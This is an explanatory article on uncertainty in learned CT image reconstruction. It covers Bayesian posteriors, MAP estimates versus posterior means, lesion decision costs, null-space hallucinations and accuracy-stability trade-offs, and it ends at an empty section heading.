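# Uncertainty in learned CT image reconstruction: what a single image hides and what a full posterior would add

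## How a CT scan becomes an image, and what a posterior is

Computed tomography (CT) images the inside of a body by sending X-rays through it from many directions. The scanner counts the photons that come out on the far side, and a reconstruction algorithm uses those counts to compute a cross-sectional map of how strongly the tissue absorbs and scatters X-rays. For decades after medical scanners came on the market in the 1970s, the algorithm was a hand-written formula or optimisation procedure. Increasingly, it is a neural network trained on past scans, an approach called learned reconstruction.

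The counts do not completely determine the image, because they fluctuate at random and some scans collect fewer of them than the image has pixels. Two images, one with a small dark spot in the liver and one without, can fit the same counts about equally well, yet the radiologist sees only one of them. Bayesian statistics instead assigns a probability to every possible image given the scan, and these probabilities together form the posterior.

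### From photon counts to a picture

In a uniform material each centimetre removes the same fraction of the photons that reach it, so the beam weakens exponentially. In a body the material changes along the way, and the Beer-Lambert law takes the form

I = I₀ exp(−∫ μ(s) ds)

Here I₀ is the number of photons that would reach the detector with nothing in the beam, I is the number expected through the patient, and μ(s) is the linear attenuation coefficient at point s on the ray. SOCR's *X-ray Imaging and Computed Tomography*, a textbook chapter from the University of Michigan, lists a coefficient of about 0.206 per centimetre for water at 60 kiloelectronvolts. Twenty centimetres of water therefore let through a fraction exp(−4.12) of the beam, or 1.6 per cent. Of 100,000 photons sent along a ray, about 1,630 reach the detector.

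Taking the logarithm turns this into a sum, so −ln(I/I₀) equals the line integral of μ along the ray. All the line integrals from one angle make up a projection, or view.

The number of photons that arrive varies from one exposure to the next. It follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, so an expected count of 1,630 photons has a spread of about 40, or 2.5 per cent. At a quarter of the dose, the expected count is about 407 and the spread is 5 per cent, so halving the relative noise requires four times the dose. A lesion one centimetre across that attenuates 1 per cent less than the water around it would raise the expected count on this ray by only 3 or 4 photons. This is much smaller than the random spread, so the lesion becomes visible only when the algorithm combines many rays.

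Gätzner and Kirschner (2026), in *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography*, write the whole measurement in two lines:

λᵢ = I₀ exp(−(Ax)ᵢ)

yᵢ ~ Poisson(λᵢ)

The image x is a list of attenuation values, one per pixel. The matrix A holds the geometry (essentially, how much of each ray lies in each pixel), λᵢ is the expected count on ray i, and yᵢ is the count that the detector records. A rule like this, including the noise, is called a forward model, and it describes what the scanner would measure for a given body. This one is simplified, because real X-ray beams mix many energies and tissue removes the lower-energy photons first. In SOCR's calculation for a typical beam, the effective attenuation of water falls by about 15 per cent over a depth of 30 centimetres.

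Filtered back-projection is the classical method for reconstructing an image from projections. Back-projection alone spreads each measured value evenly along its ray and sums the results over all angles, which produces a blurred image. The blur can be understood through the Fourier transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine spatial frequencies. Each projection supplies one line through the centre of the image's two-dimensional Fourier transform. These lines are dense near the centre, where the coarse shapes are, and sparse further out, where the edges and fine texture are, so plain back-projection gives the coarse shapes too much weight. The ramp filter corrects this by multiplying each frequency k in a projection by |k| before back-projection. Because the filter amplifies fine-frequency noise as well as edges, manufacturers taper it at high frequencies, giving up some sharpness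 for a less noisy image.

Scanners display the result in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale that sets water at 0 and air at −1000:

HU = 1000 × (μ − μ_water) / (μ_water − μ_air)

Air attenuates almost nothing, so 10 HU is about 1 per cent of the attenuation of water. Healthy liver lies near 60 HU and fat near −100. According to SOCR, the smallest difference that CT routinely distinguishes is about 5 HU. The scale makes values from different scanners comparable, though they still depend somewhat on X-ray energy (*Quantitative X-ray phase contrast computed tomography with grating interferometry*).

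### Why many images can fit one scan

Working back from measurements to their cause is an inverse problem. *Deep Learning for Computed Tomography Reconstruction* (Leuschner, 2023) gives Jacques Hadamard's classical definition, under which a problem is well-posed if every possible measurement has a solution, and that solution is unique and changes continuously with the measurement. If any of these conditions fails, the problem is ill-posed. Researchers also use "ill-posed" more loosely, for problems in which a small error in the data produces a large error in the image.

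These problems arise in CT in several ways, mostly because of efforts to protect the patient. An abdominal and pelvic CT delivers an effective dose of roughly 10 millisieverts by SOCR's figures, about 500 times that of a chest radiograph, so there is always a reason to use fewer photons. But using fewer photons makes each measurement noisier, and inversion magnifies the noise. Taking fewer views also lowers the dose and shortens the scan, but it leaves gaps between the measured lines in the Fourier transform. SOCR's rule of thumb is about 800 views for a row of 512 detector channels. Some scanners can move through only part of the circle, so their scans miss a contiguous wedge of directions. Leuschner classes reconstruction from these limited-angle scans as severely ill-posed.

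With too few views, different images can produce the same measurements. For example, if the scanner measures only the two row sums and two column sums of a four-pixel image, those sums do not determine the pixel values.

| Image | Top row | Bottom row | Row sums | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Bright falling diagonal | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Bright rising diagonal | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

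Even without noise, the measurements cannot distinguish these images. There are four sums for four unknowns, but only three of the sums are independent, because the two row sums and the two column sums add up to the same total. Adding any amount t to the top-left and bottom-right pixels and subtracting t from the other two leaves all four sums unchanged. These changes make up the null space of the scan. One more ray, through the top-left and bottom-right pixels, would distinguish the images, since its sum is 4 for the flat image, 6 for the falling diagonal and 2 for the rising one.

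The null space can be very large at realistic image sizes. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 unknowns, but 60 views with 512 detector channels each supply only 30,720 measurements. At least 231,424 independent patterns of change in the image therefore do not affect the measurements. Other changes do affect them, but by less than the noise. A full set of views shrinks the null space but does not remove the ambiguity caused by noise, so a low-dose scan can be ambiguous even when no angle is missing.

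### Bayes' rule for images

Choosing among images that fit the data requires information from outside the scan. Bayes' rule states how to combine the two:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

The factor p(y | x) is the likelihood, the probability of the measured counts y if x were the true image. It comes from the forward model. For independent Poisson counts, it is the product over all rays of exp(−λᵢ) λᵢ^yᵢ / yᵢ!. The prior p(x) is the probability assigned to each image before the scan. The left side, p(x | y), is the posterior, the probability of each possible image given the measured counts. The denominator p(y) is the same for every image and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

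In the four-pixel scan, suppose that only the three images in the table are possible, and that past experience gives the flat one a probability of 0.5, the falling diagonal 0.4 and the rising diagonal 0.1. All three predict the same sums, so they have the same likelihood and the posterior equals the prior. In general, the data cannot change the relative probabilities of images that differ only by a null-space component, because those images produce the same measurements.

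CT papers commonly summarize a posterior in several ways. The maximum-a-posteriori (MAP) estimate is the image with the highest posterior density, which in the example is the flat image. The posterior mean is the average of all possible images, weighted by their probability. In the example, it has 2.3 and 1.7 in the top row and 1.7 and 2.3 in the bottom row, so it matches none of the three candidates. The MAP estimate and the posterior mean are both point estimates, which are single images reported in place of the whole posterior. A posterior sample is one image drawn at random according to the posterior, so half of the draws in the example would be the flat image.

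A credible region is a set of images that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. The flat image and the falling diagonal together form a 90 per cent credible region. That figure depends on the prior of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and would be wrong if the prior were wrong. Gätzner and Kirschner contrast credible regions with confidence sets, for which the true image is fixed and the probability refers to the randomness of the data. A 95 per cent confidence set comes from a procedure that produces a set containing the true image in at least 95 per cent of repeated scans.

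The posterior also reduces the problem of instability. Adler and Öktem (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Inversion*, point out that small changes in the data produce only small changes in the posterior, even where the inverse problem is ill-posed in the classical sense. Two nearly equal scans can have very different best-fitting images but similar ranges of plausible ones. However, exploring the posterior has long been too slow for the clinic, because a volume of 512 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) on each side has about 134 million variables. Adler and Öktem give this as a reason why researchers with large inverse problems usually settle for a point estimate, most commonly the MAP estimate.

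### Iterative reconstruction as MAP estimation

Many methods that never mention Bayes' rule compute a MAP estimate all the same. Regularised iterative reconstruction starts from a rough image and improves it step by step until it minimises

D(Ax, y) + α R(x)

The first term measures the misfit between the data and what the image would produce in the scanner. The second penalizes images that look implausible, and α sets its weight. A popular penalty is total variation, which in its simplest form is the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. It is small for images made of flat patches with sharp borders and large for images full of speckle.

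The link to Bayes' rule takes one step. The negative logarithm of the posterior is

−ln p(x | y) = −ln p(y | x) − ln p(x) + constant

Let the misfit D be the negative logarithm of the likelihood. For Poisson counts that is the sum of λᵢ − yᵢ ln λᵢ over all rays, apart from a constant. Let the prior density be proportional to exp(−α R(x)). The right-hand side is then the iterative objective, and the image that minimises it is the one with the highest posterior density. Leuschner works this out for a different penalty, the sum of squared pixel values, with Gaussian noise. The weight α then equals the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the pixels under the prior, so noisier data call for a heavier penalty. The same argument covers total variation. An engineer who tunes α until the pictures look right has, in effect, chosen a prior. (The match is looser for programs that stop the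 iterations early to keep noise out, since they never reach the minimum.)

In the four-pixel example, the total variation is 8|t| because each of the four neighbouring pairs differs by 2|t|. If pixel values cannot be negative, any t from −2 to 2 fits the measured sums, and the penalty is smallest at t = 0. The MAP estimate is therefore the flat image, although the measurements fit every t in this range equally well. With α = 1/8, the posterior density is proportional to exp(−|t|), and the central 95 per cent credible region runs from t = −1.72 to t = 1.72, so each pixel can lie anywhere between 0.28 and 3.72. Raising α to 1/4 narrows the region to ±1.35, even though the measurements are unchanged.

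The prior therefore matters a great deal, and hand-written priors are crude. Adler and Öktem drew random images from several priors of the form exp(−S(x)), where S measures roughness, and compared them with ordinary patient CT slices. The random images look nothing like anatomy, because such formulas describe smoothness or sparsity and contain no information about what organs such as the liver look like.

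### Learned reconstruction

Neural networks supply that missing information from past scans. Most methods belong to one of three families, which use the network at different points in the reconstruction.

**Networks that clean a finished image.** The scanner's software first makes a quick reconstruction, usually by filtered back-projection, and a network then removes noise and streaks from it. Training usually uses pairs of degraded and high-quality images and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference between its output and the high-quality image, as Leuschner describes. If that difference is measured by squared error, the ideal output is the posterior mean given the degraded image.

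**Unrolled networks** imitate a fixed number of steps of an iterative method, alternating learned operations with ones based on the physics of the scan. A version in *Resolution-Agnostic Neural Operators for Multi-Rate Sparse-View CT* (2025) has three stages. In each stage, a network refines the image and a second operation adjusts it to agree better with the measured data. Training normally still requires pairs of measurements and good images, and the prior remains implicit in the network's parameters.

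**Generative models used as priors.** A diffusion model trains on high-quality images alone, learning to remove artificial noise from them, and can then turn pure noise into a realistic image. For reconstruction, the software alternates these denoising steps with corrections that bring the image closer to the scan data. Webber and Reader (2024), in *Diffusion models for medical image reconstruction*, expect such models to cope better with a change of scanner settings than networks trained on pairs, but to need a hundred or more iterations per image. *Physics-Guided Flow Matching for CT Image Reconstruction* (2026) uses a related type of generative model as a prior.

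The gain over older methods is large when data are scarce. *DM4CT* (Shi, Pelt and Batenburg, 2026) compared ten diffusion methods with seven others by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error in decibels (dB) where higher is better. On medical images with 20 views and mild noise, filtered back-projection reached 9.9 dB, the better of two total-variation methods 26.3 dB, the best diffusion method 27.9 dB, and a network trained on pairs of poor and good images 29.9 dB. The medical test data came from a single patient volume, so the ranking is less certain than the gap between filtered back-projection and all the other methods.

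Shi and colleagues also split some of the reconstructions into a part that the measurements determine and a part in the null space. Diffusion methods that only gently steered the image towards the data tended to leave more content in the null space than methods that strictly enforced agreement with the data. That content came from the prior, and it looks no different from the rest of the image.

Gätzner and Kirschner observe that both classical and learned reconstruction methods typically produce a single image with no confidence region around it. Diffusion models are a partial exception because, although each run still produces one image, runs that start from different random noise can end in different plausible images.

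## What a single best image leaves out

The MAP estimate and the posterior mean are both point estimates, but they leave out different information, and each has serious defenders.

### Where the density peaks and where the probability lies

The MAP estimate is the image with the highest posterior density, which is probability per unit of volume in the space of possible images. A small region of that space can therefore have a very high density and still hold little probability.

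Suppose the posterior for a single unknown value puts 20 per cent of its probability in a spike of width 0.01 at 0 and the other 80 per cent in a bump of width 0.1 at 1. The average density is 0.2/0.01 = 20 in the spike and 0.8/0.1 = 8 in the bump. If the two have the same shape, the mode (the point of highest density) is at 0, although the true value is four times as likely to lie near 1. The posterior mean is 0.8, which falls in the gap between them, where there is no probability.

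The mode also depends on the scale used for the values. Stretching the values near 0 threefold, but not those near 1, lowers the spike's density to about 6.7 and moves the mode to 1, even though the probability near each value is unchanged. Switching from attenuation to its logarithm can also move the mode, because it stretches some values more than others. Switching to Hounsfield units stretches all values equally, so the mode still corresponds to the same attenuation.

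The most probable image can also show no lesion even when a lesion is more likely than not. Suppose one lesion-free image has a posterior probability of 40 per cent, and 100 other images, each with a small lesion in a different place, share the remaining 60 per cent equally. The probability of a lesion is then 60 per cent, but each image with a lesion has a probability of only 0.6 per cent, so the lesion-free image is about 67 times as probable as any other.

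### Typical images lie far from the mode

The gap between density and probability widens as the number of pixels grows. Suppose the posterior for N pixels is Gaussian, with its peak at the MAP image and an independent error of standard deviation 1 in every pixel. The squared distance from a posterior sample to the MAP image is the sum of N squared errors that average 1 each, so the distance is close to √N. Its standard deviation stays near 0.7 as N grows. For a 512 by 512 image, √N is 512, and practically every sample lies between 509 and 515 units from the MAP image.

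The density falls with distance r from the mode as exp(−r²/2), but the volume of a thin shell at that distance grows as r^(N−1), so their product is largest at r = √(N−1). The share of the probability within a distance of 1 from the mode is 68 per cent with one pixel, 39 per cent with two, and 0.017 per cent with ten.

The effect also occurs in non-Gaussian posteriors. Pereyra (2016), in *Maximum-a-posteriori estimation with Bayesian confidence regions*, relies on a similar result for log-concave posteriors, whose negative logarithm g is a convex, bowl-shaped function of the image. The Poisson model of CT combined with total variation gives such a posterior. For n pixels, the probability that g(x) differs from its average by more than τn is at most 3 exp(−τ²n/16). At 512 by 512 pixels and τ = 0.03, that is about one in a million. The samples therefore concentrate near a thin shell on which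 g is nearly constant. In the Gaussian example, the density on the shell is lower than at the mode by a factor of about exp(N/2).

The MAP image is therefore atypical, because it lacks the pixel-to-pixel variation that almost every sample has, but it can still be more accurate than a sample. In the Gaussian example, the true image lies about √N from the MAP image and about √(2N) from a randomly drawn sample, because the true image and the sample vary independently around the MAP image. The sample therefore has about twice the squared error, even though it looks more like a real image.

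With learned priors, the mode can be much odder. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that steers trained diffusion models towards images of high density. It produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurred pictures, depending on the noise level at which the steering began. The training data contained no cartoons, and ordinary sampling never produced images of such high density. On one set of face photographs, the model's density estimates correlated 97 per cent with the amount of information in the image, and plainer images had higher density.

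These experiments used photographs and no scan data, and a good CT scan would rule out most cartoons. But where the data don't determine the image, as in the null space, searching for the highest density under such a prior would probably remove detail.

### How squared-error training turns doubt into a faint smudge

For example, a patient might have a 5 per cent chance, before the scan, of having a liver lesion that would measure 40 HU in tissue that otherwise measures 60 HU. If the measured counts are ten times as probable with the lesion as without it, the odds rise from 5:95 to 50:95, and the posterior probability is 50/145, or about 34 per cent.

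Now suppose that a network trained on squared error reconstructs this scan. Among training cases with data like these, about a third have the lesion, and the network must give the same output for all of them. For a pixel inside the suspected spot, an output of h has an average squared error of

0.34 (40 − h)² + 0.66 (60 − h)²

The average squared error is smallest at h = 0.34 × 40 + 0.66 × 60, or about 53 HU. It is 90 there, compared with 136 for an output of 60 HU and 264 for an output of 40 HU. To minimize this error, the network has to draw a spot about 7 HU darker than the liver, even though the true value is always either 40 or 60 HU.

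The same holds for whole images. For any output, the expected squared error equals the spread of the posterior plus the squared distance between the output and the posterior mean. Training can reduce only the second part, so the ideal network returns the posterior mean. Adler and Öktem point out that many learned reconstruction methods approximate this mean because they are trained with squared error, even though they weren't designed to do so. The match is only approximate because training data and networks are finite. The mean is also specific to the population of training patients.

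A 7 HU smudge can come from either a 34 per cent chance of a 20 HU lesion or a lesion that is definitely present with a contrast of 7 HU. If the lesion could also be in any of ten equally likely places that do not overlap, each smudge shrinks to 0.7 HU, far below the 5 HU or so that CT routinely distinguishes.

Training on absolute error would remove the lesion with a 34 per cent probability entirely, because the ideal output is then the median of each pixel, which stays at 60 HU until the probability of a lesion there passes one half.

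Adler and Öktem saw the expected fading in a patient's scan at a simulated 2 per cent of the normal dose. The average of 1,000 posterior samples was heavily smoothed, and a dark spot in the liver had less contrast than in the normal-dose image. They attribute this to a prior that favours uniform regions, and expect the bias to shrink as the noise falls. This is a single case at an extremely low dose, so it illustrates the mechanism but can't be used to estimate how strong the fading is at ordinary doses.

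### The most probable answer can be the wrong decision

At a posterior probability of 34 per cent, the most probable answer is "no lesion", but the decision to follow up also depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. Suppose that a needless follow-up has a harm of 1 and a missed lesion has a harm of 20. If p is the probability of a lesion, the expected harm is 20p for waiting and 1 − p for a follow-up. Follow-up is therefore less harmful on average whenever p exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

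| Counts favour | Probability of a lesion | Most probable answer | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesion, 5 to 1 | 1% | No lesion | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Lesion, 10 to 1 | 34% | No lesion | 6.9 | 0.66 |
| Lesion, 30 to 1 | 61% | Lesion | 12.2 | 0.39 |

In the first two rows, a MAP image that simply picks the more probable alternative shows the same healthy liver. Yet the right decision in the first row is to wait, and in the second it is to follow up, where waiting costs about ten times as much. No amount of care in reading that image can separate the two cases. (With these costs, the 5 per cent prior already lies just above the threshold, so a scan has to supply some evidence against a lesion before waiting becomes the better choice.)

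This argument is weaker against some point estimates than others. Someone who knew that the lesion, if present, must have a contrast of 20 HU could recover its probability from the posterior mean, since 7/20 is about 34 per cent. A filtered back-projection image can also retain much of what the scan recorded. Adler and Öktem cite a proof that such an image is in theory enough for drawing posterior samples, although in practice networks do better when they work from the measured data. A radiologist can also see the noise in a noisy image and know to be careful, whereas a clean MAP image gives no such warning.

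### The case for the MAP estimate

The most practical argument for the mode, or MAP estimate, is speed. For log-concave posteriors, finding it is a convex optimisation problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and standard algorithms solve it for images of more than a million pixels. Averages over the posterior require high-dimensional integrals, which according to Pereyra often take several orders of magnitude more computation than the MAP estimate. Pereyra also shows that the MAP computation yields an approximate credible region with almost no extra computation. Neural networks have reduced the MAP estimate's speed advantage over the posterior mean, because a trained network can approximate the mean in one pass.

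The MAP estimate also has a theoretical defence. A Bayes estimator minimises expected loss under the posterior for a given loss function. The posterior mean is the Bayes estimator for squared error. Textbooks commonly present the MAP estimate as the limiting case for a 0-1 loss, which is 0 if the answer lies within a small distance of the truth and 1 otherwise. The best answer under this loss is the centre of the ball of that radius that holds the most probability. According to this argument, the centre must approach the posterior mode as the ball shrinks.

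Bassett and Deride (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, showed that this is not always true. Their counterexample is a continuous density on the line with a sharp peak of height 1 at 0 and a flat-topped bump at each whole number n = 1, 2, 3, …, with height 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and width of about 2⁻ⁿ. The MAP estimate is 0. But the peak falls away so steeply that a window of width 1/64 centred on it contains a probability of only 0.0143, while the same window over the bump at 6 contains 0.0154. Narrower windows contain the most probability when centred on bumps further out. The Bayes estimates therefore tend to infinity as the window shrinks, while the mode stays at 0.

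Bassett and Deride also showed that the claim holds if, for some level α, the region where the density exceeds α is bounded and has nonzero volume. Every log-concave posterior meets this condition, and the limited range of pixel values in CT makes it easy for other posteriors to meet. The counterexample exposes an error in a proof, but it is no reason to distrust MAP images from a scanner. A stronger objection is that minimising 0-1 loss is a strange goal for radiology, because the loss penalises an image that just misses the permitted distance as heavily as one that is wrong everywhere.

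Burger and Lucka (2014), in *Maximum-A-Posteriori Estimates in Linear Inverse Problems with Log-concave Priors*, found a less artificial loss for Gaussian noise, and Pereyra (2016), in *Revisiting maximum-a-posteriori estimation in log-concave models*, extended the idea to a wider class of posteriors. Let φ(x) = −ln p(x | y). The loss for reporting u when the truth is x is the Bregman divergence

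D(u, x) = φ(u) − φ(x) − ∇φ(x)·(u − x)

This loss is the gap at u between φ and its tangent at x, which is never negative when φ is convex. When the loss is averaged over the posterior, only φ(u) and −u·E[∇φ(x)] depend on u. The average gradient E[∇φ(x)] equals minus the integral of the gradient of the posterior density, which is zero because the density falls to zero at large distances. Minimising the expected loss therefore means minimising φ(u), which gives the MAP estimate. Swapping u and x in the loss gives the posterior mean instead. For a Gaussian posterior the loss is symmetric, so the two estimates coincide.

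Pereyra proves the full result for smooth, strongly log-concave posteriors. The link between this loss and the MAP estimate still holds for total variation, which is not smooth, but not under hard constraints. If pixel values cannot be negative, as CT often requires, the best estimate under this loss is generally a shifted version of the MAP estimate. The argument also fails for heavy-tailed priors, and learned priors are not log-concave in general.

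Even where the theorem applies, the loss is derived from the posterior. Pereyra acknowledges that this is controversial when the loss depends on the data, because the statistician then defines the decision problem after seeing the data. Burger and Lucka consider it an advantage that their loss depends on the prior, since a prior captures the features that matter most in the image. That may be fair for sharp edges or isolated bright spots, but the formula does not account for a missed lesion doing twenty times as much harm as a needless follow-up. Pereyra also proves that the expected error of the MAP estimate, measured by the swapped loss, is at most n for an image of n pixels. This bound covers the image as a whole, so it does not guarantee accuracy within a lesion that occupies a hundred of its 262,144 pixels.

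Experiments do not favour the mean as clearly as the squared-error argument might suggest:

- Burger and Lucka deblurred a noisy picture of round bright spots. The MAP estimate was very close to the original, while the posterior mean was blurred and failed to separate some of the spots.
- In their CT test, with 45 projection angles, a wavelet prior and 1 per cent noise, the two images were nearly identical.
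- Pereyra removed noise from a cartoon image with a signal-to-noise ratio of 17.6 dB. The MAP estimate reached 19.8 dB and the mean only 17.7 dB. For a radio-astronomy image with a similar prior, the two estimates again looked almost the same.

The mean's poor performance is consistent with the theory. The mean has the lowest average squared error over images that follow the prior, and Burger and Lucka note that none of their test images did. Their tests show that the MAP estimate can be the better picture under a crude hand-written prior. Burger and Lucka conclude that the real strength of Bayesian methods is quantifying uncertainty, and that choosing between the two estimates is not the interesting question.

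### How far the posterior moves when the data change

Adler and Öktem also claim that the posterior is stable, which is another argument for using it. *The Bayesian Approach To Inverse Problems* (2013) illustrates the instability of classical solutions with the heat equation, where the task is to recover an earlier temperature pattern from a later one. It then proves that, under suitable assumptions, the posterior changes by at most a constant times the change in the data (for data within a limited range), a property known as Lipschitz continuity. The proof measures the change in the posterior by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two probability densities.

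Latz (2019), in *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems*, asked for plain continuity instead, which is much easier to establish. In simplified form, the assumptions are:

- Every possible set of data has some probability under every image.
- The likelihood has an upper limit. A constant is enough, though weaker conditions also work.
- For each image, the likelihood changes continuously with the data.

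Gaussian noise on a finite number of measurements satisfies all of these conditions, whatever the forward model. The result applies to the probability of any event, so a small enough change in the data can change the probability of a lesion only slightly. *Learning Informative Prior with Infinite-Dimensional Continuous Normalizing Flow for Bayesian Inverse Problem* (2026) extends the analysis to a learned prior built from a network that reshapes simple random noise through a reversible transformation.

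The MAP estimate can change abruptly after a small change in the data. If two very different images have probabilities of 51 and 49 per cent, a small shift in the data can make the second more probable. The reported image then changes completely, even though the posterior barely changes. A strongly log-concave posterior has only one peak and avoids these jumps.

The stability result requires noise. In a noise-free example from Latz, each measurement determines exactly one solution. Two posteriors from different data then don't overlap, however close the data are, so some event has probability 0 under one and 1 under the other.

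Continuity is also a weak guarantee, because it does not specify how small a change in the data has to be to have little effect. In the Poisson model, one extra photon on a ray multiplies the odds of a lesion by the ratio of the expected counts with and without it. For the faint lesion in the first section, which raised an expected count of 1,630 by 3 or 4 photons, this factor is about 1.002. But one extra photon on each of a thousand such rays multiplies the odds nearly eightfold, although each count changes by only 0.06 per cent. Random noise would rarely shift so many counts in the same direction, but a calibration error could.

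A stable posterior can still be inaccurate. For example, a posterior that equaled the prior whatever the scan showed would be perfectly stable. The theorems also hold the prior and the forward model fixed, and they describe the exact posterior, so the output of a network that only approximates it may still change sharply with small changes in the scan data.

### When the missing information would change a decision

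In the lesion example, the posterior probability changes the decision only if it lies between about 5 and 50 per cent. Below that range, the patient needs no follow-up and the most probable answer is "no lesion". Above it, reporting the most probable answer already leads to a follow-up. The practical harm of reporting a single image therefore depends on how many real scans fall within the range, which cannot be derived from theorems about modes, means or losses. That number depends on the dose, the patients and the contrast of the lesions. The harm also depends on the radiologist, who may well order a follow-up for a vague shadow after looking at earlier scans and the patient's symptoms.

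The reported probability must also match how often lesions actually occur. If lesions turned up in only 3 per cent of the cases for which the software reported 34 per cent, the average loss would be 0.6 for waiting and 0.97 for follow-up, so choosing follow-up because of the reported figure would be a mistake. Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024), in *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, stress that an exactly computed posterior is always correct under its own model. Its probabilities may still not match real frequencies, even when the method reconstructs images accurately.

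## How false structures arise: theorems and controlled experiments

A reconstruction can fit the scan data, look like ordinary anatomy and still contain a structure that the patient does not have. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give a CT example in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*. They lowered the resolution of a CT image by a factor of four and restored it with a network trained partly to produce output that is hard to tell from real images. In the restored image, one continuous loop of bowel had become two, and a plaque-like structure had appeared elsewhere. Only a careful comparison with the normal-resolution image exposed these errors, whereas most people would recognise streaks from a metal implant as artefacts without any reference.

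The false bowel loop looks realistic because the network learned from its training images what bowel usually looks like. Where the data leave part of an image undetermined, the network fills the gap with content that was typical in training. The same process can remove a real structure if normal tissue is more typical at that spot.

### Separating what the data determine from what the prior adds

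In the four-pixel scan from the first section, the falling diagonal (3, 1, 1, 3) is the sum of a flat part (2, 2, 2, 2), which the row and column sums determine, and a pattern (1, −1, −1, 1), which lies in the null space. *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2021) applies this split to whole images and looks for errors in each part.

Bhadra and colleagues use the singular value decomposition of the scanner matrix A, which breaks every image into independent patterns. The scanner multiplies each pattern by a fixed factor, its singular value. Patterns with a factor of zero are in the null space. A pattern with a factor of 0.01 reaches the data, but recovering it means dividing by 0.01, so a measurement error of 0.1 becomes an image error of 10. They therefore choose a cut-off and assign every pattern whose factor is below it to a "generalized"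 null space, so the split also covers scans with a full set of views, in which noise hides some of the patterns.

For a reconstruction x̂ of a true image x, they define two hallucination maps:

measurement map = x̂_meas − x_stable

null-space map = x̂_null − x_null, in pixels where x̂_null is not zero

Here x_stable is the image computed from the data by simple division, using only patterns above the cut-off. The measurement map can be computed without the true image, and a method can avoid the errors it shows by enforcing agreement with the data. The null-space map requires the true image, so researchers can compute it only in simulations and similar tests. If the software returns the falling diagonal for a patient whose true image is flat, the null-space map shows the pattern (1, −1, −1, 1). If it returns the flat image for a patient with the diagonal, the map is blank because x̂_null is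 zero everywhere. By design, the definition excludes methods that add nothing in the null space, so it can leave out a missed structure.

Bhadra and colleagues tested the maps on simulated magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) with a third of the usual data. They trained a U-Net, a common image-cleaning network, on 2,500 brain images of adults. They compared it with total variation and with the deep image prior, which relies on the structure of an untrained network and uses no past scans. The test set had 69 other adult brain images and 69 images, taken on different scanners, of children who had had epilepsy surgery. In each reconstruction they marked the patches with the largest null-space errors and measured the structural similarity index (SSIM) there, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images.

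| Test images | U-Net | Total variation | Deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, as in training | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children after surgery | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

These medians come from each method's own worst patches, so they do not compare the same pixels. They still suggest that a learned prior helps greatly on familiar patients but loses most of its advantage on unfamiliar ones. The U-Net did not become clearly worse than the other methods on average, but in one of the children's scans it produced distinct false structures that neither of the others showed.

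The test data also contained phase errors that the reconstruction methods did not model. In one adult brain, these errors caused a false structure in all three reconstructions. It appeared in the map of total error but not in the null-space map, because the prior had not caused it. Bhadra and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination, although it could mislead a radiologist as easily as one.

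The maps are hard to use outside research. Kc and colleagues point out that developers often lack the exact scanner matrix, that computing its singular value decomposition can take more memory than a computer has, and that there is no general rule for deciding which errors in a map are large enough to count.

### Accuracy against stability

False content can hide in the null space, which mathematicians also call the kernel. In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) ask when a method is bound to produce such content.

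Let x be an image without a lesion and x′ the same image with one, and suppose that their noise-free data, Ax and Ax′, differ by at most a small amount δ. Suppose also that a method is so good at finding this lesion that it returns an image within η of x′ from any data within δ of Ax′. Since Ax is within δ of Ax′, the method also returns an image within η of x′ for the patient who has no lesion. In the paper's terms, it has transferred a detail from one image to another. The same argument with x and x′ swapped gives a missed lesion.

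A method could escape by reconstructing both patients accurately. Its two outputs would then be at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η apart, although the data differ by no more than δ, so it would have to magnify some change in the data by a factor of at least

(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / δ

If the images are 20 units apart, the error η is 1, and the data differ by 0.1, the factor is at least 180. A measurement error of 0.1 in the wrong direction would be enough to swap one patient's image for the other's.

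The argument covers any method that returns a single image, including total variation. A hand-written penalty often avoids the dilemma by smoothing away the fine detail in both images, which makes it inaccurate. Standard network training optimizes accuracy on the training images and does not directly penalize sensitivity. *The Troublesome Kernel* warns in the abstract of its *SIAM Review* version that standard training may encourage both hallucinations and instability. The paper also proves that the best balance between accuracy and stability is generally difficult to find, and that for some problems an optimal method may be impossible to construct. A posterior avoids the dilemma because it can give both x and x′ substantial probability.

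Around the same time, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the instability in practice. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI*, they tested six networks for MRI and CT, using an optimisation routine to search for the small change to the input that would most alter the output. Changes that were almost invisible in the original image caused severe artefacts in the reconstruction. Some networks also failed to reproduce small structures added by the researchers, and some gave worse images when given more measurements than in training. Because the search was deliberate, the experiments show that harmful changes exist, but not how often a scanner would produce one by chance.

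In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks – Robustness Included?*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2022) ran a similar search against networks for several problems, including simulated CT, with total variation as a stable reference. Networks trained with ordinary techniques withstood the worst changes the search could find, and adding random noise to the training measurements helped considerably. Neural networks can therefore avoid the extreme sensitivity reported in 2020. But by the argument above, a stable network can still transfer a lesion from one patient to another, because it returns nearly the same image for both.

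### Feasible sets and unavoidable errors

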